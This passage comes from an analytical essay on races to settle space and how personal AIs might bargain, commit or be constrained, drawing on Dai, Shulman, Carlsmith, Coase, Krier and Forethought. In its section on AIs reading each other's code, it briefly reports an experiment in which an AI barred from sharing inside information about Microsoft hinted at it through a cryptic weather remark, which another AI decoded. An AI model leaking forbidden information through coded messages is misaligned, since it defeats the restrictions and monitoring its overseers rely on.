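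The second principal would lose less by waiting if she used the time to build better probes. If hers flew at 99.9% of the speed of light, they would overtake the earlier ones after about 110,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy. She would lose most of the Milky Way but could win nearly everything beyond it. She loses this advantage once everyone's probes are close to the practical speed limit, or if the first principal sends a faster second wave. Time spent on engineering can therefore make up for a late start in a race, unlike time spent working out one's values.

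### Rival civilizations

Ord's figures also leave out competition from aliens. Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they occupy. These civilizations set a deadline for other species, because any that arise after the universe has filled up won't find empty space around them. They argue that this deadline explains why humans have appeared so early in the universe's history. If they are right, humanity could lose galaxies to other civilizations as well as to the expansion of space.

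Humanity would still lose little space by delaying briefly. Suppose humanity and an alien civilization, both expanding at almost the speed of light, would meet in a billion years. If humanity left 1,000 years later, the meeting point would be about 500 light-years closer to us. Even if aliens were approaching from every direction, humanity would lose only about one part in 700,000 of the volume it would otherwise have reached.

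Nobody has seen such a frontier. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without producing signs visible from far away, so the empty sky is weaker evidence against expansion than it seems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers a simpler explanation, that life is extremely rare and the universe extremely large. Either way, a principal deciding how long to reflect has much more to fear from other people than from aliens, because other people could launch from the same solar system in the same week.

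### Copying a competitor's strategy

A principal could avoid most of this conflict by collecting resources now and deciding later how to use them. In 2019, Paul Christiano called the idea behind this the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that an actor can copy any way of gaining influence that is open to another actor with different goals and equal resources. Christiano was thinking of competition between people and misaligned AIs, and he wanted people to gain *flexible* influence, which they could use for whatever they later decided they wanted.

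The assumption draws on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. Suppose 100 players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike, and 99 of them share an aim that the last player opposes. If each of the 99 copies the lone player's policy, every player can expect 1% of the total, so the group can expect 99%. For any whole number *k* above 1, a group with at least *(k − 1)/k* of the players can secure at least that fraction of the total.

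The theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. A reader pointed out that a group with just under two-thirds of the players may be unable to secure more than half. The group must also know its opponent's policy well enough to copy it. This is harder in practice because a good strategy depends on where someone is and what they own.

The proof depends on a fixed total because its last step subtracts the lone player's 1% from 100%. If competition destroys part of the total, copying still ensures that each member of the group does as well as the lone player, but everyone may do badly. In Wei Dai's contest for a second galaxy, the two players use identical strategies and still waste half of what they started with.

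Christiano treats the assumption as a useful approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail, several of which would apply to personal AIs. An AI that serves a living person has to keep that person alive and protect them from manipulation, which an AI with fixed goals doesn't need to do. People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If 1% of principals invested everything they owned in expansion and the other 99% invested a tenth, the 1% would make about 9% of the total investment.

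Christiano thinks a majority could win back this kind of advantage, for instance by taxing savers, and could stop a dangerous minority outright instead of copying it. Dai was less reassured. He argued that if people would care much more about the long run after reflecting, even a one-time loss of influence could make them lose much of what they could have gained from the universe.

### When the more careful party gives way

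Dai devised a small game to show how strategy-stealing can fail when the total payoff isn't fixed. In this game, at most one of two players, A and B, can win, and both may lose.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning by pressing. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

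The way to solve the game is to start at the end:

- If B passes, B gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average. Pressing gives B 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so B will press.
- If A passes, B presses, and A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
- If A presses, A gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- If A surrenders, B wins for certain, and A gets 2.

A therefore surrenders. B wins without taking any risk, although A moved first and had the same button. A would have done better, averaging 2.5, if both had passed, but A can't count on B to pass.

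The result depends on *d*, the value A places on B's victory, which is 2 in Dai's version. Surrendering gives A *d* and pressing gives A 1.8, so A surrenders only if *d* is more than 1.8. If A were as indifferent to B's victory as B is to A's, *d* would be 0, A would press, and there would be a 40% chance that both lost. A's concern for the outcome saves both players from that risk but gives B the prize. A can't copy B's strategy because B's advantage comes from not caring whether both players lose.

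A principal who would rather see a rival settle a galaxy than see it ruined is in A's position. Reflection may put more people in this position if it leads them to see value in more kinds of future. They would then be more likely to give way to people who had reflected less.

Greenblatt replied that, if people had fully solved alignment, competition for long-run resources would be close to a fixed-total game, with a few exceptions. The main one was *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of space that someone could trigger and that would spread outwards, destroying everything it reached. He also expected negotiation to be easy. Dai answered that easy negotiation doesn't make the assumption hold, because in his game no other outcome would be better for both players, and the more careful one still loses out.

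Another participant defended the assumption as a way of finding exceptions, saying that people who use it usually want to know exactly why it fails in a given case and how much that matters. The participant added that only about two of Christiano's eleven reasons involve a changing total. This defence seems fair. Dai's game shows one exception clearly, but how much that exception matters depends on how much a race could destroy. A careful principal has little reason to surrender if racing would waste only a millionth of the stars, but a strong reason if it would waste half.

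### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, compared two imaginary civilizations that start settling the universe at about the same time. The *Eudaimonians* want to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives. The *Locusts* want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. If the Locusts were instead sure to win nearly everything, good values would have little influence on the distant future.

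The Eudaimonians could do this by behaving like Locusts at first. Their probes would expand at nearly top speed until they reached the farthest accessible galaxies, and only then turn to creating good lives. The instructions for doing so would add very little to the huge store of engineering and navigation data that every probe already needs. Shulman guessed that they might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. At that rate, by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the differences chance would produce.

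The reachable universe is only billions of light-years across, so the race would end long before a disadvantage that small mattered. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts could surround them. Shulman also expected accurate copying of goals to limit selection at the frontier.

He also thought the Eudaimonians could stop wasting resources before the race ended. Burning a star to speed up the next wave of probes makes sense only while there are empty galaxies ahead. As those run out, the Eudaimonians would have less reason to burn anything and could keep the last stars they settled intact.

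Hanson agreed in a comment that this could work if the Eudaimonians began with a large part of the frontier, raced as hard as everyone else, and used a star for other purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would require great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that building self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person with that much patience. Another reader questioned whether the Eudaimonians could defend their stars with few resources, since otherwise they would have to put everything they had into weapons.

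Shulman also proposed that probes could carry an instruction to obey later orders, so a principal could launch them during a race and keep reflecting on her values afterwards. An order travelling at the speed of light would reach a galaxy a billion light-years away about 10 million years before a probe launched at the same time at 99% of that speed. She could launch today, think for millions of years, and still have her conclusions arrive before the probe. Probes sent to nearby stars could wait there for instructions.

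This would protect her share, but it wouldn't stop the race. The Eudaimonians keep up with the Locusts by using the same wasteful methods, so the resources both sides burn on the way are still lost. Launching first also means she can't fully act on some conclusions she might reach later. If she decides after a century that people should have agreed on rules before anyone left, she can recall her own probes but not those that others launched in response.

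### Goals that leave no room for a truce

In a July 2025 talk about whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith separated two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been, as in an arms race or a race to settle the stars. In the second, competition puts good values at a disadvantage even if it wastes nothing.

Coordination could solve the first problem. Someone who wants happy people and someone who wants paper clips would both prefer not to burn a galaxy on the way to the next one, so they have a reason to agree to expand more slowly. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help people make such agreements.

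He considers the second problem harder, and his main example is *locust-like goals*, which value only expansion and acquiring resources. Suppose someone could reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning the one they had just settled. Even a maker of paper clips would lose material by doing this, but a settler with locust-like goals wouldn't see the burning as a loss, so offering to slow down if they did the same wouldn't help. If stars were hard to defend, everyone else might also have to join an endless arms race.

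Locust-like goals are an extreme case, and Carlsmith lists milder ones. People who refuse to lie or steal may lose to people who will. Someone who never asks whether their strategy causes suffering, even if they would be horrified on reflection, may act faster than someone who does ask. The second example is more a failure of reflection than a conflict of values, and Greenblatt extended it to the race to launch probes.

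Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least from locust-like goals. He is uneasy about this because institutions with that much control could become tyrannical or stagnant. He is also unsure how bad a world of Locusts would be. Its inhabitants would probably have to be highly intelligent to build spacecraft and outwit each other, and if consciousness comes with such intelligence, their world might contain some of what people value. He came to regret the name because it makes these beings sound like pests.

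One person who replied to the talk questioned how much Locusts could take. They put the chance that space is defence-dominant at about 80%, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances while an owner could use a small fraction of a star's resources for protection. On that estimate, doing nothing about Locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. They doubted that defence would have the advantage partly because the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack.

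But defence that takes few resources doesn't determine who reaches a star first. The 20% figure is therefore plausible only if the Locusts gain little by burning resources to move faster, or if others launch early enough to keep up with them, which people who wait to reflect would not do.

A questioner at the talk suggested that it is often hard to tell whether good or bad goals would be at a disadvantage. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could pick whichever rival goals would outcompete good ones. This gave him some hope, since competition might never produce those particular goals. Another questioner thought that partly locust-like goals would appear long before purely locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that goals could gradually drift that way, as people who begin by wanting power for some purpose come to want it for its own sake.

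### Who would want more than one solar system

Most people may never want a distant galaxy. The Sun's output, divided equally among eight billion people, would give each of them about 2,500 times the power the whole world uses today. A person who wanted a comfortable home, good health and time with their family would probably have no use for a second star.

Some goals have no such stopping point, and for them twice as many stars are about twice as good. Wanting as many happy lives as possible is one example, and some more selfish goals are also of this kind. Someone who wants to live for as long as physics allows would eventually need new sources of energy, and someone who wants to own more than anyone else needs an amount that depends on what everyone else owns.

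| Goal | Uses for a second galaxy | Would prefer that everyone slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| A good life for oneself and one's family | Few or none | Yes, if home is safe |
| As many good lives as possible | As many as for the first | Yes, if this leaves more to use |
| A universe left wild | Keeping others out of it | Yes |
| The fastest possible expansion | A base for reaching the next one | No |

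Racing favours goals that scale, partly because principals with such goals will accept large risks. Suppose a principal owns one star and could gamble it for a 1% chance of winning a galaxy of 100 billion. Someone whose wants are already met would refuse. Someone who values every star equally would accept, because the gamble yields a billion stars on average.

People disagree about how common such goals would be. In an online debate about what people would do with aligned AIs, one participant expected people to spend most of their new wealth on themselves. This participant cited figures showing that American households devoted about 3% of their spending to charity and other gifts in 2019, and argued that people today are far richer than their ancestors but not clearly more generous. Another expected selfish wants to run out once everyone was rich enough, so that most resources would go to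 moral goals that scale with wealth.

Household budgets can't settle which goals people would pursue with cosmic resources, because no household has had wealth on that scale. By Ord's count, an equal share of the reachable universe would be at least 125 billion stars per person. Most people have a mixture of goals, and the mixture may change a great deal with wealth. If someone spends 97% of their income on their family and 3% on strangers, their goals for their family may be satisfied long before the solar system's resources run out. Their concern for strangers could then determine what they want done with everything else.

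Even if only a few people wanted those stars, they could waste much of them. In the many-player version of Dai's contest, cutting the contenders from eight billion to ten lowers the waste only from nearly 100% to 90%, and two contenders still waste half. Only a single contender would have no reason to race, and that person would own nearly everything beyond the solar system.

A few contenders would start slowly, since each would own only a tiny part of the Sun's output. But each star they captured would give them more resources for reaching the next. People who had wanted only a comfortable home might then worry about a neighbour who owned a million stars. If defence took a lot of resources, their wish for safety would grow with their neighbour's power, and they might have to join the race too.

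At first, people whose wants are easily satisfied would own most of the solar system and could probably stop anyone from leaving it. But each of them would have little reason to spend resources protecting galaxies they never expected to use.

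## Bargaining between personal AIs

AIs that are capable enough to win a race for a resource should also be able to negotiate an agreement not to race. Both players in Wei Dai's contest for a second galaxy, for example, would be better off if neither spent much on it. Whenever users waste part of a resource, they could stop and share the savings, and a faithful AI would seek its principal's share. If personal AIs could make and keep such agreements by themselves, nobody would need a central authority to ration the atmosphere or the stars.

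Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* adds two arguments for relying on voluntary dealings among many AIs rather than on a single dominant AI. The first is that people can trade without agreeing on whose values are right. The second is that if one AI seemed about to take over the world, rival countries with nuclear weapons would have a reason to strike first.

### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase made the classic case for private bargaining in 1960. One of his examples was a rancher whose cattle stray into a farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, he keeps an extra steer only if it earns more than the crops it ruins are worth. If he isn't liable, the farmer will pay him to give up any steer that does more damage than it earns. The herd ends up the same size either way, but the law decides who pays.

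The Coase theorem, as usually stated, says that rational people will arrive at the best use of resources by themselves if property rights are well defined and there are no transaction costs (Lü 2025, *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*). *Transaction costs* are the costs of finding the other parties, agreeing on terms and making sure everyone keeps to them. Lü notes that both conditions are hard to define precisely. If every obstacle to a deal counts as a transaction cost, the theorem is true but means only that people reach good deals when nothing stops them.

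Suppose a band of orbit has room for two fleets of satellites, and Ana, Ben and Chloe each want to launch one. Their fleets would earn $60 million, $40 million and $30 million a year. If all three launch, collisions cost each owner $20 million a year. Chloe would still make $10 million a year and the others more, so without a deal all three launch.

Their AIs could find a better plan within seconds. If Chloe stays out, Ana and Ben each gain $20 million, so they can pay her more than the $10 million she gives up. If each pays her $10 million, all three end up $10 million better off.

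| Arrangement (yearly profit, $ million) | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, and all three launch | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Anyone may launch, and Ana and Ben pay Chloe to stay out | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Ana and Ben own the only two permits | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Ben and Chloe own the permits, and Chloe sells hers to Ana for 35 | 25 | 40 | 35 | 100 |

The last three rows illustrate Coase's point, since Ana's and Ben's fleets fly no matter who starts with the rights. The three principals still care a great deal which row they are in. The deal in the second row needs an enforcer, because Chloe could take the $20 million and launch anyway.

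### How agents would find and price harm

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) describes how AI agents could make such deals routine. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a company wants to send a diesel truck down a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent already has this information and broadcasts a high price for letting diesel trucks through. The truck's agent compares the street's fees with the cost of a detour, then pays or chooses another route. Automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part, would replace most lawsuits. If a neighbor in labor needs to get to hospital, everyone's agent drops its price to zero.

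Krier also expects agents to organize people who are now too scattered to bargain. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting more pollution from a factory. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) similarly writes that AI is "collapsing" the costs of coordination.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). They agree that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and start early, for example by looking in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. But lower transaction costs can create new externalities, as when job applicants use AI to flood employers with tailored letters. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people will be better off overall, and they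 exclude superintelligence from their analysis.

One of their examples is already in use. Cloudflare, a company that helps websites handle traffic, lets site owners charge AI agents for crawling their pages. This puts a price on the kind of load that brought down some small code-hosting sites. As with Meta's auction of computing power, charging works because the owner can turn away anyone who doesn't pay.

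### Trade between different values

When people want different things, a bargain can do more than prevent waste. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses the term for trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his first example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in exchange Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for what they see as a larger moral gain.

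His second example is closer to a race. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Since the two gifts would largely cancel out, they agree to give the money to Oxfam, which both support. Rivals who were about to spend resources working against each other could make the same kind of agreement.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) applies moral trade to the cosmic endowment. Suppose one group wants a pleasant society of a familiar kind, and another wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Ord counts 20 billion reachable galaxies, so the second group gives up one 20-billionth of them.

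Sometimes two groups can use the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might together create a society whose members have both. But such overlap is unlikely if each group values each extra star as much as the last and has very particular plans for it. Even then, both groups could gain by agreeing not to race.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, of two kinds. Victoria needs *factual trust* that Paul has stopped eating meat, and *counterfactual trust* that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Checks and escrow help with factual trust, and Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make contracts "iron-clad". Contract law can't do much about counterfactual trust. Paul's personal AI might know better than anyone what he would otherwise have done, but if it is loyal to Paul, Victoria has little reason to trust what it tells her.

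### No agreed starting point

Bargaining begins from what each side already has a right to do. Krier accepts that AI agents can't decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He calls this a constitutional choice, and would start from existing law and let democracies revise it. That is reasonable for street noise, but existing law leaves open how much of the Sun's light or how many stars anyone may take.

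Without agreed rights, what each side can demand depends on how well it would do in a race. Suppose two principals could share a prize worth 100. If racing would leave each with 25 and they split the gain from avoiding it equally, each gets 50. If racing would leave one with 40 and the other with 10, the same rule gives them 65 and 35. Both therefore have a reason to spend on racing capacity before the talks, and that spending is wasteful even if the race never happens.

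They could avoid much of this by agreeing early, before anyone knows who would win. Another reason to agree early, according to Forethought, is that people are easier to satisfy before they are rich, while they still want things they can soon have enough of. But an early agreement commits people before they have finished reflecting.

The leader might also break the agreement later. Krier discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it, since nobody above them can enforce the promise. A principal who controlled most of the solar system's industry would be in the same position. Krier's remedies are transparency and automated auditing, which would expose a broken promise but might not reverse it.

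### Holdouts and free riders

When a deal needs everyone's consent, each person has a veto. If each of 1,000 people is 99.9% likely to sign, the chance that all of them sign is 37%. With 10,000 people, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. Some of those who refuse will be *holdouts*, who would accept the deal but want a larger payment.

Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members do best by answering honestly, because everyone receives the same amount and exaggerating only risks losing the deal. But if every member must consent, the payment has to satisfy the most reluctant one, who can raise it by exaggerating. The club can prevent this by going ahead without its last few members' consent, but it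 then overrides people who didn't agree.

He also proposes charging people a percentage of whatever price they demand. At 2%, someone who claimed a view was worth $10 million would owe $200,000 a year. The fee would discourage absurd demands, but someone needs the authority to collect it.

Free riders cause a different problem by staying out of the deal. Suppose a third firm joins the two in the fishing bay. The best total is still 60 boat-days, and if each firm fishes 20 of them, each earns $1,200. If one firm quits the deal and the other two keep acting together, the bay in effect has two users again. The quitter fishes 40 days and earns $1,600, while the other two get $800 each.

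A *conditional commitment* can remove this temptation. Each firm's AI commits to the limit only as long as the other two keep to it. If one quits, the others do too, and each firm's profit falls from $1,200 to $900. AIs might make such commitments more believable because they could carry them out automatically, whereas a person might relent.

In a large group, as with the million pumpers, carrying out the commitment would mostly hurt those who had kept to the limit. If a million users could each expand as much as they liked, and all but nine acted as a single user, there would in effect be ten users, who would together keep only 33% of the possible surplus. The nine could still expect the group to tolerate them, and everyone would prefer to be one of the nine.

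*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce the spending that other firms depend on. It considers giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for her, but a worker's deal with her own employer can't prevent harm that passes between firms. The firms can't sustain an agreement among all of them either, because each would still gain by automating even if negotiation cost nothing.

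The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club" whose members limit their emissions and penalize only outsiders, by putting tariffs on imports from countries that don't limit theirs. The tariffs give outsiders a reason to join if they need to trade with members, but a self-sufficient colony around another star might not need to.

### AIs that can read each other's code

Conditional commitments require each side to know what the other has committed to. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose a program holds back if the other program is identical to it and otherwise races. If both players submit this program, both hold back. If one player submits anything else, the other's program races, so neither gains by switching. Later researchers found more flexible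 programs that can cooperate even when written differently.

If personal AIs could inspect each other in this way, they could avoid some races without an outside enforcer. But a modern AI consists of billions of numbers that nobody can yet read like a short program, and each side would also have to prove that it was running the code it showed. Foresight Institute treats inspection as only one of several ways to control an agent, along with limiting what it may do and monitoring the effects. It describes an experiment in which an AI forbidden to reveal inside information about Microsoft gave a cryptic answer about the weather, which another AI decoded as bad news about the company. So reading what AIs write to each other is not enough to know what they have agreed.

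Inspecting Ana's personal AI today gives Ben little assurance if she can order it to break their deal tomorrow. A binding commitment has to bind Ana too, so her AI would no longer take direction from her alone on matters the deal covers.

### Private information

Bargaining can also fail between just two honest and careful agents. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them. They proved that when it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can complete every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The buyer gains by understating what the good is worth to her, and the seller gains by overstating what it is worth to him, so some worthwhile deals fall through.

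Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an item at somewhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A trade is worthwhile when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, which is half of the time. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's value is higher by at least 25, which happens 28% of the time. They still get 84% of the possible gains, because the missed deals are the least valuable. The loss can be far worse in large groups. Economists have shown that if everyone has a veto over a shared project, the chance that they agree can shrink toward zero as the group grows, even if the project is clearly worthwhile.

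The theorem assumes that people can't prove what they know. AIs might relax that assumption by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. Krier mentions these proofs. Two people could also let a neutral program question both their AIs and report only whether a deal was possible. But how much a person wants something is harder to prove than how much money they have. Shahidi and colleagues also expect some agents to withhold information to get better prices.

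*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests language models on a supply negotiation in which one side has private information, under 16 combinations of the buyer's demand, who proposes first and how patient the agents are. The theory behind the test predicts that a rational buyer will either reveal or hide its demand depending on patience, so AIs that lose almost nothing by waiting won't necessarily be more honest.

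### Threats that reward recklessness

In the earlier example, two principals who would each get 25 from a race split a prize of 100 equally. Suppose one of them can commit to a more destructive race, which would leave him with 15 and his rival with 5. Avoiding that race would gain them 80 in total, and splitting this gain equally gives him 55 and her 45. He does better by threatening something that would hurt them both, as long as it would hurt her more. As in Dai's button game, the person who minds ruin less has an advantage.

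Threats can also exploit what someone cares about. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Bob will probably regret that Alice exists, whether or not he gives in. If bad outcomes can outweigh good ones, using even a small fraction of the universe's resources to carry out threats could destroy most of its value. If considerate people rarely make threats, they could lose most of their resources to those who do.

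Ord describes a milder version, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. The orbital deal has the same weakness. Once Ana and Ben have paid Chloe to stay out, a fourth person with no interest in satellites could announce a fleet and ask for money too.

The usual reply is that nobody should give in to threats. If everyone knows that Ana's AI never does, threatening her is pointless, and AIs could hold to such a policy more firmly than people do. But the other side may have committed just as firmly to carrying out its threats. Ana's AI also has to tell threats from ordinary offers. Chloe's is an offer, because she would profit from launching even if nobody could pay her. The fourth person is making a threat, because their only reason to launch is to be paid not to. Telling the two apart requires the counterfactual trust that Ord considers so hard to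 establish.

Krier concedes that bargaining can't deal with someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen, and leaves that to the state. The same would apply to anyone able to destroy everything within reach. Forethought says it isn't obvious whether people with very different values would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

### People and beings without an agent

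Someone without a capable AI might sign away valuable rights or never hear about the negotiation. Krier proposes publicly funded vouchers or computing credits so everyone has a basic agent. That would narrow differences in skill, but not in wealth. As he points out, a poor farmer who needs cash might sell pollution rights cheaply even if the pollution does a lot of harm. Krier would therefore settle some community questions by equal votes instead of willingness to pay.

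Paying everyone who is affected also invites fraud, because one person might pose as thousands of victims. Shahidi and colleagues discuss proof-of-personhood systems, such as one that scans people's irises, as a way to check that each agent acts for a different human.

Future people, animals and any conscious digital minds have no personal AI to bargain for them. Moral trade gives them some protection, since people who care about them can pay others to treat them well. Forethought thinks a minority could greatly improve the lives of digital beings this way if the improvements were cheap. But these beings would then depend on someone being willing to pay, and the payments could encourage others to threaten them.

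### What language models do when they negotiate

Early experiments suggest that AI agents trade much better when they are given working institutions than when they have to invent their own. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good and told it to obtain a different one, with one action per round. Barter worked at very small scales, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped only slightly. The agents could also issue IOUs, but these were never used as money, even though the agents could explain why using them that way would make sense. When Imas and Krishnan added an exchange with money, the success rate rose to 100%.

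An exchange helps partly because it reduces the number of connections agents need. Twelve agents can form 66 pairs and a million can form about 500 billion, but each agent needs only one connection to an exchange. Better models might barter more successfully, but the number of possible pairs would be the same. The experiment used goods that an owner can withhold from anyone who doesn't pay, so it provides little evidence about free riding.

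*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether enforceable agreements help AI models cooperate. Two copies of the same model cross a four-by-four board, giving up a chip of the matching color to enter each square. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and the highest possible joint score is 140.

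Wyse and colleagues tested six language models on 80 boards of a game. In one version, players promise to pay for each other's later moves but can break those promises. In others, they can first negotiate a contract, which is either written as code and enforced by software or written in plain language and interpreted by a separate language model. The researchers found that contracts can produce better joint results than ordinary trading.

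The models did poorly when one player could reach the goal alone and the other couldn't, which is the case closest to a negotiation between a leader in space and everyone else. They were also older or smaller than the best models of 2026, and they had an enforcer they couldn't evade. Talking reduced overuse in the fishery games too, but those agents had only one lake and five users to discuss.

### A breach discovered two million years later

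A deal between galaxies would be especially hard to check. In an example from Forethought, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources for *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run digital copies of Earl. Both would gain, but a computer running copies of Earl might look the same from far away as one running hedonium.

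Even if Earl could tell the difference, the news would take about two million years to reach him. If Andy cheated from the start, Earl would keep his side of the bargain all that time, and stopping then wouldn't undo what Andy had already gained.

Suppose each side gives up 1 unit a year by keeping the agreement and gains 2 from the other's cooperation. Andy gains 1 unit a year by being honest for as long as the trade lasts, or 2 a year by cheating until Earl finds out two million years later. He therefore gains more by cheating unless the trade would otherwise have lasted more than four million years. Andy might cheat even if he were infinitely patient. If the trade had a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending for some unrelated reason, he would gain 1 million units on average by being honest and about 1.7 million by cheating.

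Earl could warn Andy's other trading partners, but the warning might take even longer to reach them. An enforcer could stop Andy in time only if it were already in Andromeda, perhaps having travelled with the first probes.

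## Allocation and enforcement before expansion begins

An enforcer that travels with the first probes must already have rules to enforce. People would therefore have to decide who may take what, and how to stop anyone from taking more, while everyone still lives around one star.

### Why the rules must come before the launch

Suppose someone launches a probe at 99% of the speed of light, and nobody else notices for a year. The fastest possible response is a radio message telling the probe to turn back. The message would catch up with the probe 99 light-years away, and the probe would turn back only if it had been built to respond to such messages. If the same person had launched probes in every direction, those probes could have reached more than 10,000 stars by then.

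Nobody could launch such a probe in secret today, because it takes too much energy. The 5 kg antimatter probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would need at least 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules (760 TWh) to reach that speed, over one and a half times what all data centres used in 2025. But someone with an equal per-person share of the Sun's output could supply it in about a minute. Inspectors could enforce a launch rule now by watching a few sites, but they might have to watch billions once industry had spread through the solar system.

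Punishing settlers after they arrive is harder still. Forethought points out that even when news of a conquered galaxy reaches the neighbours, it's unclear who should respond. An expedition would be difficult and take a lot of resources, so each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the response to others. Enforcement would therefore have to be local and prevent violations rather than punish them.

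### Ostrom's conditions between the stars

Ostrom studied villagers and fishers who could see each other's cows and boats. Her eight conditions fare unevenly when the users live light-years apart.

| Ostrom's condition | Between the stars |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Easy for the resource, since astronomers can map stars, but hard for the users, since anyone with a launcher can join them |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Only if colonies can adapt rules that people wrote before anyone had seen the place |
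| Users can change the rules | Very slowly |
| Monitors answer to the users | Only if the monitors are in the same star system |
| Penalties that start small | Not for harms that nobody can undo |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Within a star system, but not between distant ones |
| Outsiders accept the right to organize | Depends on how much the common rules leave to each colony |
| Local groups inside wider ones | Possible, but the wider groups react slowly |

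A vote across the Milky Way would take about 150,000 years, even with the count at its centre, because the proposal has to travel up to 50,000 light-years outwards, the votes have to come back, and the result has to go out again. Small penalties for a first offence work when the harm is easily undone, as when a fishing crew in Alanya overstayed at a good site and could move on the next morning. They fail for space colonies because a colony's first offence might be to burn a star, which can't be undone.

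How badly Ostrom's conditions fail depends on distance. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who co-wrote the paper on aestivation, distinguishes three scales in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, which hardly matters. Delays of years or decades between nearby stars resemble those that ancient empires coped with, and people who lived much longer would mind them less. He thinks distance could have the consequences critics of settlement fear only across thousands of light-years or more. Ostrom's conditions could therefore work inside a single star system and perhaps among a few neighbouring ones.

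### What bans, limits, claims and a single authority would prevent

| Instrument | Launching too early | Wasteful spending on speed or numbers | Taking other people's stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary launch ban | Prevents it until the ban ends | Postpones it | Postpones it |
| Limit on speed or spending | Can make it worse | Prevents most of it | Does little |
| Assigned claims | Removes most of the reason for it | Removes most of the reason for it | Forbids it, but needs an enforcer |
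| Singleton | Can prevent it | Can prevent it | Can prevent it if its agents are there |

A temporary launch ban would sacrifice little if everyone obeyed it, since by Ord's figures even a million years of waiting puts only 0.02% of the now reachable galaxies out of reach. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for long deliberation before anyone settles space, because the first settlers would control vast resources and could lock in today's values.

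*Space governance*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that seriously delaying expansion may require more international agreement than is feasible, since companies expect profits in space and governments fear that their adversaries will dominate it. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), which defends markets and democracy for the far future, objects to the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. It considers the idea liberal in the abstract but at risk of becoming illiberal in practice. A launch ban would have to hold back people who had finished reflecting as well as people who had barely started.

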